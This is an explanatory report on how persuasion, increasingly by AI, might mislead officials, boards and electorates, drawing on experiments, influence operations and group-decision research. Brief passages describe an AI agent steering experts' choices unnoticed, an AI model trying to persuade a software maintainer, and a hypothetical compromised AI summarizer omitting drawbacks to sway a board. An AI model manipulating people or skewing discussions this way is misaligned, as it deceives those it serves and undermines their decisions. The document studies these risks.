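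The specialists were mostly unaware of how much they had deferred to the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that an AI system could talk experts into a clear mistake. Deferring on a close call is also less worrying than deferring on an obvious one. But many government decisions are close calls. If the city's analysts use an AI agent to assess the parking contract, the agent could favour a traffic forecast, a discount rate and a comparison city that are each reasonable but together make a loss look like a saving. The mayor would then read a report by trusted staff and might never have talked to an AI system. Being hard to persuade in person gives an official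 little protection against this.

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked with fellow participants before revising their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse. Nobody had told ChatGPT to sway them. A single share price over a short period is weak evidence about executives' judgment in general, since optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate in another month. But the study is one of the few to compare advice from AI with advice from peers.

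The evidence about top government leaders is anecdotal. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *TIME* report that President Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, while Musk visited the Oval Office. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

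*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer decided the operation. The answer may well have been accurate, too. But the episode shows how a leader comes to rely on an AI adviser. Grok's owner introduced it to Trump in person, so hours of his attention were available, which is hard for an AI system to get from voters. The answer supported a course that Trump was already considering. One successful prediction also raised his opinion of the chatbot, although it is fairly easy to predict that people will cheer the fall of an unpopular ruler.

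Two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, responded by asking the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots as presidential records. The Korea Times reports that they also asked whether outside companies could see those exchanges. Both points address weaknesses. A company that could read a president's questions would know what he was undecided about and which answers he liked.

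Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, doubts there is any simple way to check whether a president is still in control or is only endorsing a machine's conclusion. She argues that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is to have a network around them that holds that power to account. She adds that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the sources it lists, so somebody has to look them up. Unlike most voters, a president has staff who could do this. But the staff would have to be willing to tell the president that the chatbot was wrong, and if the president liked the answer, they would face the same pressures as any other adviser.

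## What have influence operations against leaders and against publics achieved?

An influence operation is an organized and usually covert effort to change a target's views or decisions. Some operations have targeted whole electorates, and others a single commander or a few ministers. Others have faked public opinion to sway officials. These cases come from real politics and war, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody knows what the target would have done otherwise.

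### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

In the best-measured operation against a public, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, used accounts that posed as Americans to post on American social media before the 2016 presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023). They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the vote.

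Most of those people could have seen very few of the agency's posts. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median feed contained none. The posts also went mainly to people who already agreed with them. Researchers generally think the agency wanted Donald Trump to win, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many of its posts as Democrats or independents.

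Respondents who received more of the posts did not move towards Trump's positions on eight issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They would probably have detected an effect of 0.36, the size found for the open conversation with an AI about basic income, but might have missed one of 0.1.

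The best estimate of the effect on votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, which is indistinguishable from zero. In 95% of the simulations, any shift towards him was below 0.7 points. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of 0.7 points among them would be about 0.15 points of the whole electorate, unless they passed the messages on to others. A decisive effect is therefore unlikely, but not impossible, because three states with margins below 0.8 points decided the election.

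The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the posts had no effect, and it covers one platform. Russian intelligence officers also stole emails from Democrats that year and arranged their publication. Those emails reached voters through ordinary news coverage, which a count of posts from fake accounts would miss.

### What AI developers have caught

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the attention posts received depended more on the popularity of the accounts that posted them than on the use of AI-generated content. AI can still make fake accounts cheaper to run and improve their writing.

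OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Researchers use the scale to describe an operation's reach, according to the think tank CFR. A high rating therefore means the material spread widely, though people may not have believed it.

| Operation | Route | Evidence of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin accounts criticizing US data centres and tariffs | Comments and images, mostly on X | Little or no engagement | 1 |
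| Russian-origin "International Burke Institute" | Fake expert institute promoted on several platforms | Most posts had few views | Low 3 |
| Chinese-origin criticism of the US in Latin America | Long articles in regional media, some perhaps paid for | Possibly a much wider audience than on social media | 4 |
| Iranian-origin fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
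| Russian-origin research centre in Latin America | Unwitting local staff, forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The operators posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, a worry many real Americans already had. OpenAI has an interest in this debate because it depends on data centres, but it found no sign that the campaign had shifted opinion.

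The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. The two ratings come from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation was the first level 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted.

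The operations that reached the most people used audiences that others had already built. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. Their seven invented journalists did much better by pitching articles to editors. To reach a large readership, they had to persuade about a dozen small or midsize outlets. Even when an electorate is distributed, a few people often decide what reaches it, and they are easier to approach than millions of readers.

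The Russian operation relied even less on AI-written propaganda. Its research centre employed people in Latin America who did genuine research and apparently did not know whom they worked for. Bot Mutiny notes that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Some of the claims of success come from those reports and may be exaggerated, because the operators had a reason to please their superior, like the analyst in Prendergast's model of yes men. The fact-checks and official denials are better evidence that some of the forgeries spread, although people may deny a story that hardly anyone believed.

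Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI openly as well. In October 2025, the Republican committee for Senate races released an advertisement in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke a line the real Schumer had given to a news outlet. Its effect on votes is unknown. The experiments described earlier suggest that a short video persuades less than a long conversation with an AI system, but a campaign can show a video to people who would never start that conversation.

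### The German command in 1944

One of the most famous deceptions of a country's leaders predates AI. In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy but wanted the German high command to expect the main attack near Calais, at the shortest crossing from England. They invented an army group in south-east England, placed it under General Patton, and supported the story with dummy equipment and false radio traffic. British intelligence also controlled nearly all of Germany's agents in Britain. Three days after the landing on 6 June, one of them, Juan Pujol García, reported that Normandy was a diversion, and his message reached Hitler's headquarters. The Germans halted some reinforcements bound for Normandy and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

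Historians disagree about how much of this the deception caused. German commanders already expected an attack near Calais, so the Allies mainly had to keep them from changing their minds, which is easier than convincing them of something new. The Germans also overestimated how many divisions the Allies had, which made a second landing seem plausible.

The false story reached Hitler through intelligence officers who could compare reports from several agents, but this offered little protection because the British were writing all of those reports. Another rare advantage was that the Allies could read many coded German messages, so they could see which lies the Germans believed and adjust those lies. A company that ran the chatbot a leader consulted every day could get similar feedback from the leader's questions.

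One success against one command shows that such an operation can matter enormously, but not how often such operations work. Few persuaders also have the resources of an army preparing an invasion.

### Impersonating officials

AI now lets people with far fewer resources imitate someone a leader trusts. In May 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an impostor had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and contacted senators, governors and business executives. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers. In June, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The State Department suspected that the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. An official said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

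Five failures are weak evidence that officials are hard to fool. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in twenty. Even one minister's confidential reply could have been valuable to the impostor. Convincing a minister that Rubio is on the phone would give the impostor a trusted voice, but the impostor would still have to persuade the minister to change a policy.

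In December 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior American officials since at least 2023 and were approaching the officials' relatives and acquaintances. The warning is evidence that the attempts continued, but not of how often they changed a decision. The persuader can also be an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute has reported a case in which one tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project.

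### Letters from invented constituents

A persuader can also change what an official thinks voters want without changing the official's own judgment. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested part of this approach in 2020 by sending 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest using the students' emails as examples. Each email took a left-wing or right-wing position on one of six issues, such as gun control or taxes.

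*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators' offices answered 17.3% of letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by machine. The gap was small but statistically significant. Reply rates were almost identical for letters on gun control and health policy. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate was about four points lower for machine-written letters.

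Some offices did recognize that letters were machine-written. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father, and others lacked local details. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, and they can easily add the name of a local school. Some legislators had such small districts that they could spot a fake from the name alone, but this is harder in a large district.

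The student letters were also fake, since no constituent had decided to write them. The experiment shows that a cheap machine could imitate constituents nearly as well as students writing by hand. It does not compare either kind of letter with letters from real voters.

Replies also do not show whether the letters affected legislators' votes or other decisions. Kreps and Kriner used replies as a proxy for how credible an office found a letter and how much it cared about responding. An assistant may have written the reply, perhaps from a template, and politicians have good reason to answer voters politely even when they intend to ignore their advice. The researchers did not measure votes and had no comparison group of legislators who received no letters.

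Officials can sometimes expose a fake message by replying to it. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who answered emails supporting a gas pipeline. The supposed senders had not written the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. A reply exposes the fake only if the persuader used a real person's name and contact details, because a persuader who invents a person with a working email address can answer the reply.

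### Why a false public might work

Officials have reason to care about letters because writing one takes effort. A person who spends an evening on a letter about gas heaters probably cares about the issue and may vote based on it. AI makes letters weaker evidence of that concern by removing the effort.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposals face strong public opposition, and that 80% of those draw a flood of letters, compared with 5% of the rest. A board would then receive 16 floods that reflect strong opposition and 4 that don't, so it could be 80% sure that any given flood was real evidence of opposition. If companies used AI to raise that 5% to 60%, the board would receive 48 misleading floods alongside the 16 real ones, and a flood should make it only 25% sure. A board that didn't know about the AI letters would keep treating floods as good evidence and drop many proposals that few people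 oppose. A board that did know would discount all letters, including the genuine ones.

The second problem already worries some campaigners and politicians. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, predicts that AI-generated comments will make all public comments less credible. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asks in the same article, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

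Officials often misjudge public opinion, as the surveys of foreign policy elites showed, so they may not recognize when it is faked. But the elites' errors persisted despite decades of polling, which suggests that beliefs about the public can resist evidence. An official who ignores accurate polls may also ignore fake letters that contradict those beliefs. A forger does best by confirming what an official already suspects about voters.

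Earlier crude attempts were easier to detect. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules that require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. One campaign produced more than 8 million comments, and a student on the other side generated 7 million with a script. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. A language model could have avoided this repetition by wording each comment differently.

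### The South Coast air district

The clearest recent dispute over whether public opposition was real concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, and heat pumps would have risen to 90% of sales by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

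Public records later showed that the comments had come through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign. Klink was a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients included the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

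The district's staff became suspicious and contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed sending a comment, and three said they knew nothing about the one in their name. Several messages from supposedly different people also came from the same CiviClick address, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted.

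Three denials out of five cannot establish how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not random, because people surprised to learn of a letter in their name may be keener to answer. People who had ticked a box months earlier may also have forgotten doing so. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion.

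Takemura reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI to personalize messages. He had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would mean that about 4% responded, which is believable for a real campaign. The district also did not conclude that AI had written the comments. The evidence therefore does not establish the headline's claim that "AI-generated comments" swayed the decision, because it shows neither that AI wrote the comments nor that they changed the outcome.

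People inside the agency said the comments almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", but he had an interest in advertising his success. Supporters of the rules also had a reason to blame their defeat on fraud. Nobody has published evidence that any board member changed sides because of the emails.

The members faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 a court had struck down a ban on gas in new buildings in Berkeley, California. Klink said almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, and many opponents worried about the cost.

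The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted against them had supported them. As the earlier calculations showed, a nearly evenly split board can be easy to sway. The 20,000 comments could therefore have defeated the rules by influencing only two people, but if all seven members would have voted no anyway, the comments did not affect the outcome.

Later events did not settle these questions. Environmental advocates pressed for an investigation, and Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) quotes a state senator who supported the request. No formal inquiry had begun when Takemura wrote. In September 2026, California enacted a law that bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), still lets people use AI to help with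 their own letters. The ban would not cover a company that used ordinary software to put people's names on letters without their consent.

A similar case has since emerged around San Francisco, where regulators were considering when to enforce a rule against gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the comments opposing the rule. A business group had hired the company, and the oil company Chevron had given that group about $150,000 in the same period. Neither would say what the money was for. The agency's staff recommended a one-year delay, though again nobody has shown that the comments caused it. But 85 comments can seem like a lot to an agency that usually hears from a few people, so a persuader might need far fewer than 20,000.

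In the parking contract example, the five hundred invented residents could influence a mayor who worries about re-election, and could also influence all five board members at once. Each member would see the same apparent public support, so the members' errors would no longer be independent. A referendum would weaken this deception because invented residents cannot vote. They could still make real voters think that everybody else supported the contract, but the company would have to change how those people voted.

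### Which operations go unrecorded

Researchers learn about operations against publics and operations against leaders in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. The Russian posts had no measurable effect, while one deception helped the Allies win a campaign, but this difference does not establish that leaders are easier to persuade than publics.

An operation against a public leaves posts that anyone can count, including those nobody liked, so the record includes many failures. Attempts to persuade a leader usually take place in private. The leader may never mention a failed attempt, or even notice it. After a successful one, the persuader wants to keep it secret, and the leader may not know about it or may be ashamed to admit it. Britain, for example, kept its control of the German agents secret until the early 1970s.

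The public record can understate or overstate how often attempts to deceive leaders succeed, depending on which attempts become known. Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts succeed. If half of the failures become public because the targets notice them, but only one in ten successes does, the record will contain 35 failures and 3 successes, a success rate of 8%. If historians instead uncover half of the successes but only one in twenty failures, the record will contain 15 successes and 3 or 4 failures, a success rate of about 80%. The recent impersonations resemble the first case and stories of wartime deception resemble the second, so neither gives a usable estimate of the true success rate.

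AI developers' reports have the same gap. OpenAI rated the public side of one operation at the low end of level 2 but had too little evidence to judge its covert approaches to individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not a typical sample. Developers also see only what people do with their own services. OpenAI reports that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where no American company could observe them. OpenAI has a record of one person associated with Chinese law enforcement asking for help planning such an operation against Japan's prime minister only because he used ChatGPT instead of a local model.

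## Does group discussion correct a planted error or spread it?

Suppose the company has convinced the chair of the five-member board that the parking contract will save the city $3 million a year, when it would lose $1 million. The chair's belief is a planted error, a mistake that a persuader deliberately introduces into a group. When the members discuss the contract before voting, someone who has read the accounts may point out the loss, or the chair may persuade the others.

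The voting formula ignored group discussion, and the models of private persuasion allowed for it to either correct a planted error or spread it. Which is more likely depends on how people discuss decisions. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in groups that nobody was trying to deceive.

### The Bay of Pigs and groupthink

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The CIA had trained the exiles, and President Kennedy had approved the invasion after several meetings with his senior advisers. The group believed that the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, but a map would have shown that the mountains were about 80 miles from the beach, across a swamp. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, wrote memos against the plan but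 said little in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert told him to stop pressing his objections.

The psychologist Irving Janis used this case and others to develop his theory of groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive group to suppress doubt for the sake of agreement. As Esser (1998) recounts in the research review *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis compared four disastrous decisions with two good ones. He concluded that groupthink is likely when a group is close-knit, is cut off from outside opinion, has a leader who promotes a favourite option, and follows no methodical procedure. He later added similar outlooks, high stress and low self-esteem to these conditions.

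Janis also listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe they cannot fail and are morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. Doubters keep quiet and others pressure anyone who speaks up, so everyone seems to agree. Some members act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group, as Robert Kennedy did with Schlesinger's objections.

Esser describes a 1989 reanalysis in which McCauley concluded that members of the Bay of Pigs group agreed in public without being convinced in private. In four of the other groupthink decisions he examined, members had sincerely come to accept the group's view. A planted error is easier to correct when members still have private doubts, which a secret first vote might reveal, than when everyone has sincerely accepted the error.

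### How groupthink fared in tests

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, and people who look for signs of bad discussion before a known disaster will usually find some. According to The Psychologist, Janis relied on case studies and apparently considered experiments sterile and artificial.

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, made the most careful check of the historical record. According to Esser, they compared published accounts of ten decisions with descriptions of ideal groupthink and ideal careful discussion. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases. They did not find groupthink behind the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, so a decision can turn out badly without it. Faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted pressure to agree, but its cohesion did not. Their method still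 relied on historians who also knew how each decision had turned out.

Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and likewise found little support for the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. In several, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict friends.

The evidence against directive leaders was more consistent. Groups whose leaders pushed a view generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer solutions, although one study found that they considered more solutions. In a 1985 experiment by Leana, groups tended to adopt the solution a directive leader announced early, even though their members privately agreed with the group's choice less than members of other groups did with theirs. The studies used small groups working on exercises, so the effect may be larger or smaller on a real board. But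 they used many different tasks and ways of creating a directive leader, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one design.

An influential chair can remove much of a board's protection, because a formally distributed decision then depends largely on one person. Suppose again that each of the five members has a 30% chance of giving in, but that the chair now speaks first. Each of the others has a 60% chance of giving in if the company has convinced the chair, and about a 17% chance if it hasn't. Each member's overall chance of giving in is still 30%, but the company now wins 26% of the time, compared with 16% when members decide independently and 30% with a lone mayor.

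### Facts that only one member knows

Even without a domineering leader, a group can miss an error that its members have the facts to correct. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both.

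In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four bad ones. The four members together still had all the facts, but each member's share favoured the wrong option, so they could work out that A was best only by combining what they knew. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile.

| What members read | Chose A before discussion | Chose A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
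|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Part of the facts, mostly favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Part of the facts, favouring B for some and C for others | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion made the fully informed groups better and the others slightly worse. Stasser and Titus had told all participants that their colleagues might have information they lacked, but only seven of the 38 groups with scattered facts chose A. In each of those seven, at least two members had favoured A from the start.

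One reason is that more people can bring up a fact that is widely known. Suppose each member of a five-person board independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all five know is missed only if none of them mentions it, so it comes up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

The company could exploit this without lying. Suppose it sends every board member a brochure with three real advantages of the contract. The contract also has five serious drawbacks, but each is known to only one member. For example, one has read the penalty clause, and another has heard about a lawsuit elsewhere. Everyone arrives with three reasons to approve and one to refuse. On average, the discussion brings up 2.5 of the advantages but only 1.5 of the drawbacks. Unlike the prosecutor with several judges, the company gains by telling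 everyone the same thing, as long as the counterevidence remains scattered among the members.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies later confirmed that scattered facts are a serious obstacle. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when facts were scattered than when everyone had them all, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the amount of privately held information a group brought out, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on such information. A board therefore seems to benefit more from hearing every member's facts once than from dwelling on a few. The correlations could partly reflect abler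 groups both sharing more information and making better decisions. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected decision quality.

Neither paying participants nor adding more of them reliably solves the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid participants for choosing the best candidate, but groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Participants had forgotten some of what they read, so they could not have shared it all. Tausczik and Huang ran online discussions with 4 to 32 participants and found that medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

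Members' beliefs about the task may matter more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students discussed a murder mystery whose critical clues were scattered among them. 67% of groups identified the culprit when they believed they had enough evidence to do so, compared with 35% when they believed the evidence was insufficient and they could only make a judgment. A persuader would therefore prefer the board to treat the contract as a matter of vision or taste rather than a calculation someone can check.

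Researchers design hidden-profile tasks so that first impressions mislead, which is the situation a persuader would try to create. These failure rates are not estimates of how often real boards err, because in ordinary decisions the facts that everyone knows often point the right way.

### Hearing a fact and using it

Members may also hear a correction but give it too little weight. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) studied individuals and found that most failed to identify the best option if their initial information had been misleading. Participants judged new facts by whether those facts fitted their existing preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2010 calculation that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if their members shared everything they knew.

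Stating preferences early makes this worse. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants found the best option when they didn't know their colleagues' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if members exchanged facts before preferences, but only 7% if they began with preferences. The company would therefore want the board's meeting to open with each member stating a preference.

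Disagreement can help a group correct a shared error, but not reliably. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when nobody had initially favoured the right candidate. Stasser and Titus, however, had found no such benefit when they split support between two wrong candidates. Still, the Schulz-Hardt result suggests that a persuader who convinces the last sceptic on a board gains more than that person's vote, because the last sceptic is also the person most likely to make the others look at the evidence again.

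### AI systems that run the discussion

An AI system can prompt quiet members and keep track of what they have said. Two experiments have tested whether this helps groups solve hidden profiles, with different results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose the best of three invented cities for a sporting event. The facts given to each member favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o, which had no information about the cities, encouraged everyone to contribute and kept a list of pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

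The reason seems to be how members weighed the facts. If the AI-assisted groups had simply counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Their choices depended much more on what they heard about their initial favourite than on what they heard about the better city. Around 90% of all groups in the experiment were unanimous and most of them were wrong, so a unanimous vote is poor evidence that a discussion has removed an error.

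In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had better results with 138 groups of three that chose among job candidates. The AI system, GPT-5, read the chat and intervened only when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument for another option would help. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with this help, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it. The success rate was the same whether the AI system wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

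A newer model and better-timed interventions may account for the difference between the two experiments. The starting positions may also matter. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they had to sort out a disagreement. In the city task, all the members began with the same mistake, which is closer to the effect of a company sending everyone the same brochure.

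Some of the improvement may also have come from groups agreeing more often, rather than from better use of information. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether right or wrong. When the AI system wrote privately to members, their groups did not reveal significantly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without help. More frequent agreement would help a planted error just as much as the truth.

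Neither experiment gave the AI system a preference of its own. If the company could influence the system that summarizes the board's discussions, that system could omit a drawback from the summary or prompt only the members who liked the contract. The experts adopted an AI agent's technical preferences without noticing, so a board might miss this too, although nobody seems to have tested it on a group.

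### Who listens to whom

Group members listen to some people more than others, which affects how far an error spreads. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the simplest kind of influence by asking people to estimate facts and then showing them other people's estimates. The estimates became more alike but no more accurate. A group whose estimates converge may therefore feel surer of its answer without having better grounds for it.

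In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that the effect of sharing estimates depends on how the group's members are connected. When everyone had about the same number of connections, the group's average estimate improved, because people with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. When everyone saw the estimate of one central person, the group moved towards that estimate, whether it was right or wrong.

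The improvement in the decentralized networks depended on accurate people being the least likely to change their minds. A persuasive AI could make people who are wrong more resistant than people who are right. For example, a board member who has spent hours with a well-informed chatbot may defend a false figure more firmly than a colleague defends the true one, because the board member has more arguments ready.

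Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson (2010) analysed a simple model of this process. Each person starts with an estimate and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own and other people's estimates. The fixed weights represent how much each person trusts each of the others. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, the estimates normally settle on a single number.

Suppose the chair believes that the contract will save $3 million a year, while the other four members correctly believe that it will lose $1 million. If all five give each other's estimates and their own the same weight of 20%, everyone arrives at

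0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2.

The group now expects a loss of $0.2 million, which is too optimistic, but it still refuses the contract.

Now suppose each of the other four gives half the weight to the chair's estimate and half to their own. The chair also gives half the weight to the chair's own estimate and divides the rest equally among the other four. Everyone then arrives at

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.

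The group expects to save $1 million and signs, although four of its five members started with the right figure. More discussion doesn't correct the error because all five now agree.

A chair who refuses to revise is even more damaging, because more discussion then makes the group's estimate worse. If the others keep giving the chair half the weight, their estimate goes from a loss of $1 million to a saving of $1 million, then $2 million, then $2.5 million, and approaches the chair's $3 million. Experiments on power found that powerful people tend to discount advice, so a persuaded chair may well behave like this.

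Adding members does not help if they all listen to the same person. In a group of 100 where the chair gives half the weight to the other 99 combined, and each of them gives half to the chair, the chair's initial estimate counts for half of the group's final estimate. If all 100 listened to each other equally, it would count for 1%. Golub and Jackson proved more generally that, in their model, a growing group's final estimate approaches the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Their proof assumes that people's initial estimates are independent and right on average, and a campaign directed at everyone would violate that assumption.

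Centralized networks also have an advantage in the same model. If the company can reach only one ordinary member, that person's error counts for 20% of the result when everyone listens equally, but for only 12.5% in the five-member group that relies on its chair. A group with a hub is safer while the hub is well informed and protected, but the hub is an obvious target for the persuader. The hub may be the member everyone considers the expert on traffic rather than the formal leader.

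### Hearing the same thing twice

In the averaging model, people keep using the same weights however often they have heard the same opinion. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) described a closely related mistake, which they called persuasion bias, in which people treat repeated information as if it were new. Someone can then gain influence by being well connected, even if their information is no better than anyone else's.

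Suppose a board member thinks the contract has a 30% chance of being good for the city, so the odds are 3 to 7. A consultant's favourable report is strong enough evidence to double those odds to 6 to 7, a chance of 46%, so she still leans towards refusal. But suppose three colleagues each honestly repeat the report's conclusion to her, and she mistakes them for independent sources. She then doubles the odds three times, to 24 to 7, and becomes 77% sure that the contract is good, although the single report is still her only evidence.

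She could avoid the mistake by asking each colleague how they know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people often don't ask, and that they fail to correct for repetition. Hidden-profile discussions create many chances for this mistake, because members repeat facts that everyone knows more often than facts that only some of them know.

People also easily lose track of where a claim came from as they talk. The consultant may tell the chair, who tells the treasurer, who mentions it to a third member as something "people at city hall" are saying. If the chair later hears the claim from that third member, it can seem to confirm what the chair already believed. Someone on a board of five might trace the claim back to the consultant in a few minutes, but this is much harder among 60,000 voters, so repetition probably helps a persuader more in a referendum than on a small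 board.

### Advice to individuals and to groups

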